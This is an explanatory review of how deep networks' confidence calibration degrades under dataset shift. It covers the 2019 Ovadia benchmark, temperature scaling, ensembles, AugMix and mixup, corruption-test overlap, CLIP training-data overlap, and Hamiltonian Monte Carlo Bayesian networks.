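How overconfident a network is on shifted data depends on the method and on how much the data have changed. Measuring this requires test data that differ from the training data by known, increasing amounts and still have correct answers. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind ran seven methods on such tests. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best in most of the tests.

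### The methods and the tests

The researchers compared a baseline, a plain network with its softmax confidence, against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference to the last layer only. They tuned the methods on held-out data from the training distribution, without using shifted examples, and did no tuning for ImageNet.

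| Data | Task | Shifted or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ten digits | Digits rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts; letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of object | 16 kinds of image damage at five strengths; house numbers |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes | The same kinds of damage |
| Newsgroup posts | Ten discussion topics | Posts on ten other topics; sentences from an unrelated collection |
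| Criteo advertising data | Whether a user clicks on an ad (37 million records) | Categories such as codes for products or sites, replaced at random with growing probability |
| Bacterial genomes | Ten classes of bacteria | Sequences from 60 other classes |

The damaged photographs come from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which researchers still use widely. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published both datasets in 2019, having made them by artificially damaging ordinary test photographs. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) lists 19 kinds of damage for CIFAR-10-C, including several types of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds at five strengths, which makes 80 damaged versions of each test set. The original labels remain correct after the damage, so this is a covariate shift.

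The table below gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. An upper quartile of 0.288 means that the ECE was about 0.288 or higher on a quarter of the versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
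| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | not run | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |

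On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles all have a median error below 0.05, so each does fairly well on at least half of the damaged versions. They differ more at the upper quartile, where the error is 0.110 for ensembles, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, the upper-quartile error for ensembles is about a third of the plain network's.

On ImageNet, dropout cut the median ECE from the plain network's 0.102 to 0.043 but raised the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its probabilities were less informative. Temperature scaling lowered the median Brier score only to 0.726, while ensembles lowered it to 0.667. Most of the Brier score on heavily damaged images comes from mistakes that recalibration cannot remove.

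### Why temperature scaling falls behind

A case with two classes is enough to explain the weakness of temperature scaling. Suppose the logit of the network's answer always exceeds the other logit by $z$, so that its confidence at temperature $T$ is $\sigma(z/T)$. If a share $a$ of the held-out answers is right, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$-a \log \sigma(z/T) - (1-a)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(z/T)\bigr)$$

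This is smallest when the confidence equals the accuracy, $\sigma(z/T) = a$, which gives

$$T = \frac{z}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

For the network that stays at 90% confidence, $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and fitting the temperature on held-out data gives $T = 1$. If accuracy falls while the logits stay the same, the temperature required to calibrate the network rises quickly.

| Accuracy on the new data | Temperature needed |
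|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 5.4 |
| 50% | no finite value |

The held-out examples all come from the situation in the top row, so they can't be used to determine which of these temperatures the new data will need. Choosing $T = 5.4$ as a precaution would make the network underconfident on familiar data, with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy. Fitting the temperature to labelled examples from an even mix of familiar data and data with 60% accuracy would give $T = 2$, and 75% confidence on both halves.

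Temperature scaling still lowered the error on damaged CIFAR-10 images, probably because the plain network was already overconfident on undamaged ones. The fitted temperature was therefore above 1, which also lowered confidence on the damaged images, though by much less than needed.

This side benefit disappears when a network is already well calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image encoders, nearly all pretrained, kept their weights fixed and trained only a new last layer for each of four satellite and aerial image tasks. Average ECE on clean images was below 0.04, so temperature scaling had little to correct. With artificial clouds added at the third of five strengths, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

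In the 2019 benchmark, temperature scaling raised the median ECE on the advertising data from 0.097 to 0.113 and worsened the Brier score. This can happen when a network is slightly underconfident on the held-out data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including shifted inputs on which the network was already overconfident.

In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) object that temperature scaling also applies one temperature to all confidence levels, although miscalibration is much worse at some levels than at others. They report better calibration under shift when the temperature depends on how a prediction's confidence ranks against the confidences on the held-out data.

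### Tests in which the ranking changed

Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary test images of handwritten digits, but it had by far the best Brier scores when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was generally less confident than the other methods, and its high-confidence predictions were more often correct. When given letters, most of the other methods classified them as digits with high confidence, while variational inference was less certain.

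This success didn't carry over to larger problems. To train a variational network on CIFAR-10, the researchers had to limit the method to one layer in each residual block, remove a standard normalisation step, change the activation function and tune the starting values carefully. The network's upper-quartile Brier score of 0.604 was second-best, behind the ensembles' 0.572. They struggled to get the method to work on ImageNet or on the recurrent network for newsgroup posts.

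On the advertising data it failed completely, with an ECE of 0.254 and a Brier score of 0.512 at all three quartiles, so the amount of shift made no difference. A network that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every ad would score about the same, since users clicked on roughly a quarter of the ads.

The last-layer variants were sometimes worse than the plain network. On CIFAR-10 both had a higher median ECE, and on newsgroup posts both gave more wrong answers with high confidence, especially for the unrelated sentences. But on ImageNet, last-layer dropout reduced the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.071. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better than the other last-layer methods.

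On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the chance of replacing a category exceeded 60%. The ensembles' median ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's, at 0.100 against 0.097, although their median Brier score was better, at 0.366 against 0.385. Both Brier scores are close to the score of about 0.38 that a forecaster would get by ignoring the ad and always giving a 25% chance of a click. At the median level of shift, the plain network was no more useful than that constant forecast.

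On newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about the ten unfamiliar topics than about the ten familiar ones. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics.

The genome test was the hardest. The networks were about 80% accurate on the ten classes of bacteria they were trained on. The researchers mixed in sequences from the 60 unknown classes, for which any answer is wrong, and looked only at answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Fewer than 65% of these answers were right, even for ensembles, the best method. A laboratory using this threshold to filter out unknown bacteria could see a different error rate, because the figure depends on how many unknown sequences are in the mixture.

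### Ensemble size, network width and disagreement

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage could come from size alone. To check, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters in each layer. On moderately and strongly corrupted images, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. The test only doubled the width, so it does not show how ensembles compare with much larger or better single models.

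Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the benefit. Dropout and variational inference also gained little from more than about five samples. For the last-layer methods, extra samples made almost no difference at any number, which fits the idea that their samples hardly disagree.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026). They followed the 2019 protocol on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, four ensemble members and four dropout samples. They report that their results for the single network, dropout and the ensemble closely reproduce the earlier ones. They also added BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive substitute for an ensemble in which all members share one set of weights and each member rescales them slightly.

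| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, strongest damage | ECE, clean | ECE, strongest damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.558 | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.578 | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.575 | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

The single network's accuracy dropped from 94% to 56%. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 98% to 88%, while the ensemble's fell further, to about 78%, which was still some 20 points too high. On the damaged images, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between members' predictions, a measure of their disagreement, was 0.176 for the ensemble, 0.088 for dropout and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. Methods whose members disagreed more had smaller calibration errors.

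Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests support the same conclusion. Each of their ensembles consisted of five last layers on top of the same fixed network, so every member received the same distorted signals from a cloudy image. These ensembles helped only partly. For one network, averaging lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud strength but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

However, ensemble members that share weights can still disagree. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) trained members that share nearly all their weights, with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100-C, the damaged version of CIFAR-100, the ECE of four such members rose from 0.054 at the weakest damage to only 0.065 at the strongest. The ECE of an ordinary deep ensemble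 of four networks rose from 0.056 to 0.167. The advantage was much smaller with another architecture, where the ECE at the strongest damage was 0.202 for the weight-sharing members and 0.221 for the deep ensemble.

### How well the conclusions have held up

Later evidence supports the warning against choosing a model by its calibration on familiar data. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under clouds, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the clean and cloudy rankings was 0.07 at the third cloud strength and 0.04 at the fifth. The rankings at those two strengths had a correlation of 0.72 with each other. So some networks are better calibrated under clouds than others, but testing them on clean images doesn't show which ones.

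The same study also tested withholding the least confident 10% of answers, as the hospital with a confidence threshold would. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage grew, because too many wrong answers had high confidence. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The clouds are artificial, and the heaviest cover the whole scene and reduce average accuracy to 15%, so part of this test is harsher than a user would normally face.

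Ensembles can also be too uncertain. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, tested models that predict numbers instead of classes, on data that included a Californian housing dataset. They created a shift by removing the most extreme values of two important features from the training data and testing on them. The ensemble's typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, on a scale where the data run from 0 to 1, while the single network's rose to 0.54. But the ensemble's average variance under shift was 0.417, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.65, more than three times its typical error. The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood. The single network had the best calibration scores, judged by how often the true values fell inside its prediction intervals, despite its much larger errors.

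In one of Suteu and Şerban's tests, an ordinary ensemble stayed well calibrated at every strength of damage. They tested deep ensembles of four networks at each strength and averaged the results over 15 kinds of damage. Two of the three network types in the table are convolutional and were trained only on CIFAR-100. The third, a vision transformer, was first trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

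| Network and test set | Ensemble accuracy, weakest to strongest damage | Ensemble ECE, weakest to strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network with 50 layers, CIFAR-100-C | 68.5% to 35.7% | 0.064 to 0.221 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100-C | 75.8% to 49.0% | 0.056 to 0.167 |
| Pretrained transformer, CIFAR-100-C | 87.4% to 62.8% | 0.054 to 0.171 |
| Pretrained transformer, ImageNet-C | 76.1% to 43.9% | 0.015 to 0.009 |

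In the last row, accuracy falls by 32 percentage points and confidence falls by almost the same amount. A single transformer's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.096 on the same images, so averaging accounts for part of the result. Pretraining alone can't explain the rest, because the pretrained transformer was as badly calibrated as the wide residual network on the most heavily damaged CIFAR-100 images. However, the two transformer runs started from different weights. The ImageNet run used a version trained with extra augmentation (random alterations of the training images), while the CIFAR-100 run used one trained with the original, lighter recipe.

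## Data augmentation on corruption benchmarks, and whether training resembles the test

Augmentation may explain part of that transformer's good calibration on damaged photographs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on robustness to image damage. The augmentation method AugMix cut calibration error on damaged CIFAR-10 images by nearly two thirds. The main objection to such results is that the altered training images may resemble the damaged test images, in which case the test no longer measures how a network copes with unfamiliar data.

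### How AugMix works

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) alters each training image using simple operations such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colours.

1. Draw three random chains of one to three operations, each with a random strength, and apply each chain to a separate copy of the image.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to one.
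3. Average this mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version.

If the weights in step 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original gets a weight of 0.4 in step 3, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the three altered copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but the averaging keeps the result close to the original.

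The training loss then has two terms. With $p_0$ for the network's probabilities on the original image, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for those on the altered versions, and $M$ for the average of the three, it is

$$-\log p_0(y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\text{KL}\bigl[p_i\,\|\,M\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct class $y$. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the network gives all three versions the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ.

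The researchers measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The table gives averages over four network designs. Adversarial training uses images deliberately altered to cause errors, and mixup blends pairs of training images.

| | Error rate, damaged CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, damaged |
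|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.0% | 0.057 | 0.230 |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 0.110 | 0.119 |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 0.036 | 0.085 |

Error on ImageNet-C is measured relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. AugMix lowered this relative error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and it also lowered the error rate on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from varying the alterations. With one of the four network designs, random chains of alterations alone reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains reduced it further to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term brought it to 11.2%.

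### Higher accuracy or lower confidence

Augmentation can reduce overconfidence on damaged images by raising accuracy or by lowering confidence. Suppose a network has 95% confidence and 73% accuracy on damaged images. If training on altered images raises its accuracy to 89% and leaves its confidence unchanged, the gap shrinks from 22 points to 6. AugMix more than halved the error rate, so much of its improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy.

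Training on altered images can also lower confidence. When the images change every time, a network is less likely to fit them perfectly and become overconfident, because it keeps making mistakes and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. But the consistency term doesn't directly reward correct confidence. It doesn't penalise a network that gives the same wrong class 99% on all three versions of an image.

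More of mixup's improvement in calibration comes from lower confidence. On damaged images, it halved the calibration error but reduced the error rate by only 5.5 points. On clean images, it more than doubled the calibration error, to 0.139. The mixup networks were right on about 95% of clean images, so their average confidence there can't have been more than about 5 points too high, and most of the calibration error must come from confidence that was too low. AugMix improved calibration on both clean and damaged images.

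### The overlap objection

To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that excluding corruptions by name may not be enough. They trained networks on images made by overlaying altered copies, as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a great deal, and several shifted copies of an image laid over one another look much like motion blur. Colour operations didn't help at all.

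To measure such resemblance, they passed images through a network trained without the augmentations and recorded the output $\hat{f}$ of its last hidden layer. An alteration $t$ is then represented by the average change it causes:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest of many random alterations $A$ drawn from the scheme:

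$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\rVert$$

They used the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs to see only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it, though brightness was an exception.

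To test with less overlap, they wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that lay farthest from the old ones in the same feature space. These included sparkles, a checkerboard of hidden squares and patterns of concentric waves. They matched the difficulty of the two sets, so that a network with standard training had the same average error on both. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation took off the error rate.

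| | ImageNet-C | New ImageNet corruptions | CIFAR-10-C | New CIFAR-10 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (alterations found by automatic search) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in part of the image) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 11.1 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds a type of noise that is also in the old test set, lost most of its benefit on the new set. AugMix kept 60% of its benefit on ImageNet and 70% on CIFAR-10. Five other models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new set, which supports the explanation that the augmentations helped more on the old set because they resembled its corruptions.

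The AugMix figure for ImageNet is probably still too favourable. Nearly half of the remaining benefit comes from a single new corruption, blue sample noise, on which the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues admit that this noise is conceptually similar to the old impulse noise and that their distance measure may not have captured the similarity. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard corruption, AugMix's benefit on the new set is only about 3 points.

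So excluding the test corruptions by name prevents the most obvious overlap, but the training augmentations can still resemble them. Part of AugMix's gain survives on dissimilar corruptions, so resemblance doesn't explain all of it. Broad augmentation schemes may simply be more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into dissimilar development and test sets, much as researchers already split images.

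Their experiments measured only accuracy. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, later measured calibration too, both on the new corruptions and on renditions, which show ImageNet objects as paintings, cartoons, toys and the like. They ran AugMix without its consistency term. Their own method, PixMix, blends training images with fractals and similar patterns.

| Calibration error | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Renditions |
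|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| Mixup | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.446 |
| AugMix | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| PixMix | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.110 |

AugMix reduced calibration error by 23% on the old corruptions and by 28% on the new ones, so its calibration benefit carried over better than its accuracy benefit. But its calibration error on the new corruptions was still higher than standard training's on the old ones. Mixup reduced calibration error on both sets of corruptions but more than doubled it on renditions, so a gain on corrupted images doesn't guarantee one on other kinds of shift. PixMix did best throughout, although its fractals may happen to resemble some of the new corruptions.

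### When ensembles and mixup make each other worse

Since ensembles and augmentation each improve calibration under shift, combining them seems an obvious step. With mixup, the combination harms calibration on familiar data. Mixup blends two training examples, including their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a picture of a dog blended with one of a cat gets the label 70% dog and 30% cat. This discourages extreme confidence, and *On Mixup Training* (2019) reported that it improved the calibration of single networks.

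Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, applied mixup to every member of an ensemble. Mixup raised the accuracy of deep ensembles of four networks on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.7% to 97.1%, but it also raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.062. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.094. The ensembles had become underconfident. Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble had the same problem.

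For example, suppose two networks sort 100 familiar pictures into two classes. Both are right on 90, and they disagree on the other 10, where each is right on five, so each is 95% accurate. With standard training, each network's confidence is always 0.98, which is slightly too high. Averaging their predicted probabilities leaves the confidence at 0.98 where they agree and lowers it to 0.50 where they disagree. Mixup lowers each network's confidence to 0.90 without changing its answers.

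Now suppose the pictures are damaged. The networks agree on 70 of the 100 pictures, and they are right on 55 of those. Each network is also right on 15 of the other 30. Their confidence stays the same.

| ECE | Familiar pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 0.030 | 0.280 |
| Average of two standard networks | 0.018 | 0.136 |
| One mixup network | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Average of two mixup networks | 0.090 | 0.080 |

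The average of two mixup networks has the worst calibration in the table on familiar pictures because it is underconfident. Where the two networks agree, they are always right, but their confidence is only 0.90. On damaged pictures, the average has the best calibration because the standard networks are far too confident there. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in practice with BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, where mixup raised ECE from 0.028 to 0.097 on clean images and lowered it from 0.191 to 0.088 on damaged ones.

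Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the effect of averaging exactly for two classes. Let $D(p)$ be a model's Brier score, computed here on the probability of one class, minus the score it would expect if its own probabilities were true. $D$ is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For $K$ models with equal weights,

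$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} D(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The last term is never negative, so averaging moves $D$ towards underconfidence, and moves it further when the members disagree more. This helps if the members are overconfident, but makes calibration worse if they are calibrated or already underconfident.

Wen and colleagues' remedy was to turn mixup on or off separately for each class. After each pass through the training data, they compared accuracy with average confidence for each class on held-out images, then switched mixup off for classes on which the network was underconfident and left it on for the others. Easy classes such as cars and ships got mixup in fewer than 10% of the passes, while cats and dogs got it in more than 80%. With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE on clean images from 0.097 to 0.023. On damaged images,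 ECE was 0.089, almost the same as with ordinary mixup.

The fix worked less well for deep ensembles, where ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images fell only from 0.094 to 0.052. Rahaman and Thiery propose averaging the members' predictions, then fitting one temperature to the average. But that temperature is fitted on in-distribution data, and Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to their method didn't improve calibration on corrupted images.

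AugMix leaves labels unchanged, so Wen and colleagues expected it to combine well with ensembles. It did on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.006 on clean images and 0.033 on corrupted ones. But on CIFAR-100, adding AugMix to a deep ensemble raised ECE on clean images from 0.021 to 0.051, while lowering it on corrupted ones from 0.138 to 0.067, so leaving labels unchanged doesn't fully prevent the conflict between augmentation and ensembles. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports gains on both familiar and shifted data from giving each member a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images.

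Researchers are still working on the underconfidence that mixup causes. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) confirms that confidence falls rapidly as the blending gets stronger, and proposes another correction.

### Test domains already present in web-scale training data

Many newer image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web. These collections already contain blurred images and sketches, so nobody needs to add them. CLIP, a widely studied example, learns to match images with their captions. It does far better than ImageNet-trained networks on renditions, but researchers disagreed about whether it generalises better or has just seen more renditions.

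*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes an experiment that removed the training images most similar to the test images and retrained the model. Performance hardly fell, which suggested that the model was generalising. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) overturned this reading by showing that the reduced training set still contained about 11 million renditions, which had the same style as the test images but were not near-copies of them.

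They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION, a public web collection. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of this size and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
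| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative drop on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The experiment doesn't measure calibration, but it makes good calibration on renditions weaker evidence that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar domains.

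Models trained on web images may already have seen the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that web images with the same blur, noise and compression are easy to find. It introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The distorted images are farther from the LAION web dataset than ImageNet-C is (about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections). With 16 broad classes to choose from, a large web-trained model correctly classified 99.8% of clean images, but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images covered with stickers.

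Those low scores come partly from the difficulty of the distortions, as well as their unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a standard model could only guess, whereas Mintun and colleagues had matched the difficulty of their old and new sets. Training the model on the distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the images still contain much of the information needed to classify them. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on these distortions, which were probably absent from the models' training data. This is evidence of real progress in handling unfamiliar images, at least in accuracy.

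Having similar images in the training data is not enough either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP-based model on some domains and tested it on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the web data used for pretraining predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the pretrained model matched the image with the text of its correct label predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst matches and nearly perfect for the best. But this score comes close to measuring whether the model could already classify the image correctly before fine-tuning, and computing it requires the image's correct label.

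Newer test data can still resemble the training data if they come from a familiar domain. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tests pretrained forecasting models on data recorded after every model was released, so none can have seen the test values. When related models were compared on identical series, those familiar with the domain from pretraining still had an advantage. In one of the five domains, a classical statistical method ranked first, and in another nothing beat repeating the previous season's values.

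## Bayesian networks sampled almost exactly, tested on corrupted images

Augmentation and ensembles improve confidence estimates under shift without following the Bayesian formula, while methods that try to follow it had mixed results in the 2019 benchmark. A natural explanation was that variational inference and dropout approximate the posterior too crudely. Many researchers expected that averaging predictions over the true posterior would give higher accuracy on damaged images and suitably lower confidence. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this by sampling the posterior about as exactly as anyone could. The resulting Bayesian average beat a large ensemble on clean images but did no better than a single ordinary network on damaged ones.

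### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the training data. This product is easy to compute, but the constant that normalizes it is not. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the constant by moving through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the popularity of one such method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), to its use of gradients, which suppress random wandering.

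HMC treats the current weights $w$ as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. The particle has a momentum $m$ and a total energy of

$$H(w, m) = -\log\bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$$

Each iteration has three steps.

1. Give the particle a random push by drawing $m$ from a normal distribution.
2. Let it slide for a fixed time, simulated in many small steps. Every step needs the gradient of the loss on the whole training set.
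3. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$, and otherwise stay put. An exact simulation would conserve energy, so this step corrects for numerical error.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer residual network, using about 41,000 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. Each iteration took 70,248 small steps and roughly an hour on 512 of Google's specialised chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 iterations of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 networks to average. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. They present HMC as a research tool and call it impractical for most applications.

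### Accuracy and calibration on damaged images

The corrupted images came from the 2019 benchmark. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is related to HMC but needs less computation because it uses small batches of data and skips the accept-or-reject step.

| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, damaged (average) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
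| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC went from first place to last on the corrupted images, behind all the cruder methods. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that the gains of earlier Bayesian methods on such images may be a sign of *poor* approximation. HMC was still slightly better than the ensemble at giving familiar images higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. It ranked a CIFAR-10 image above a photograph of a house number 88% of the time, against 85% for the ensemble.

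The HMC study describes its calibration results on corrupted images as mixed. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports numbers for the same HMC samples, including ECE and a signed version, accuracy minus confidence, from which the average confidence can be calculated. Its ordinary networks were more accurate than those in the HMC study, so the rows differ in more than the method of averaging.

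| | Accuracy, clean to weakest damage | Average confidence, clean to weakest damage | ECE, clean to weakest damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% to 83.4% | 83.5% to 77.0% | 0.069 to 0.066 |
| Ordinary network | 92.5% to 87.2% | 97.0% to 95.2% | 0.045 to 0.080 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% to 90.3% | 94.1% to 90.6% | 0.010 to 0.014 |

HMC was underconfident by about seven points on clean images and by about six on slightly corrupted ones. Its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, as expected from the Bayesian argument, while the ordinary network's confidence barely changed. HMC's problem under mild corruption is therefore its high error rate rather than overconfidence.

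*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network. On average, HMC's ECE on corrupted images was lower than an ordinary network's, but under heavy corruption it was much higher than a deep ensemble's. At the greatest strength of impulse noise and pixelation, it was also higher than the ordinary network's.

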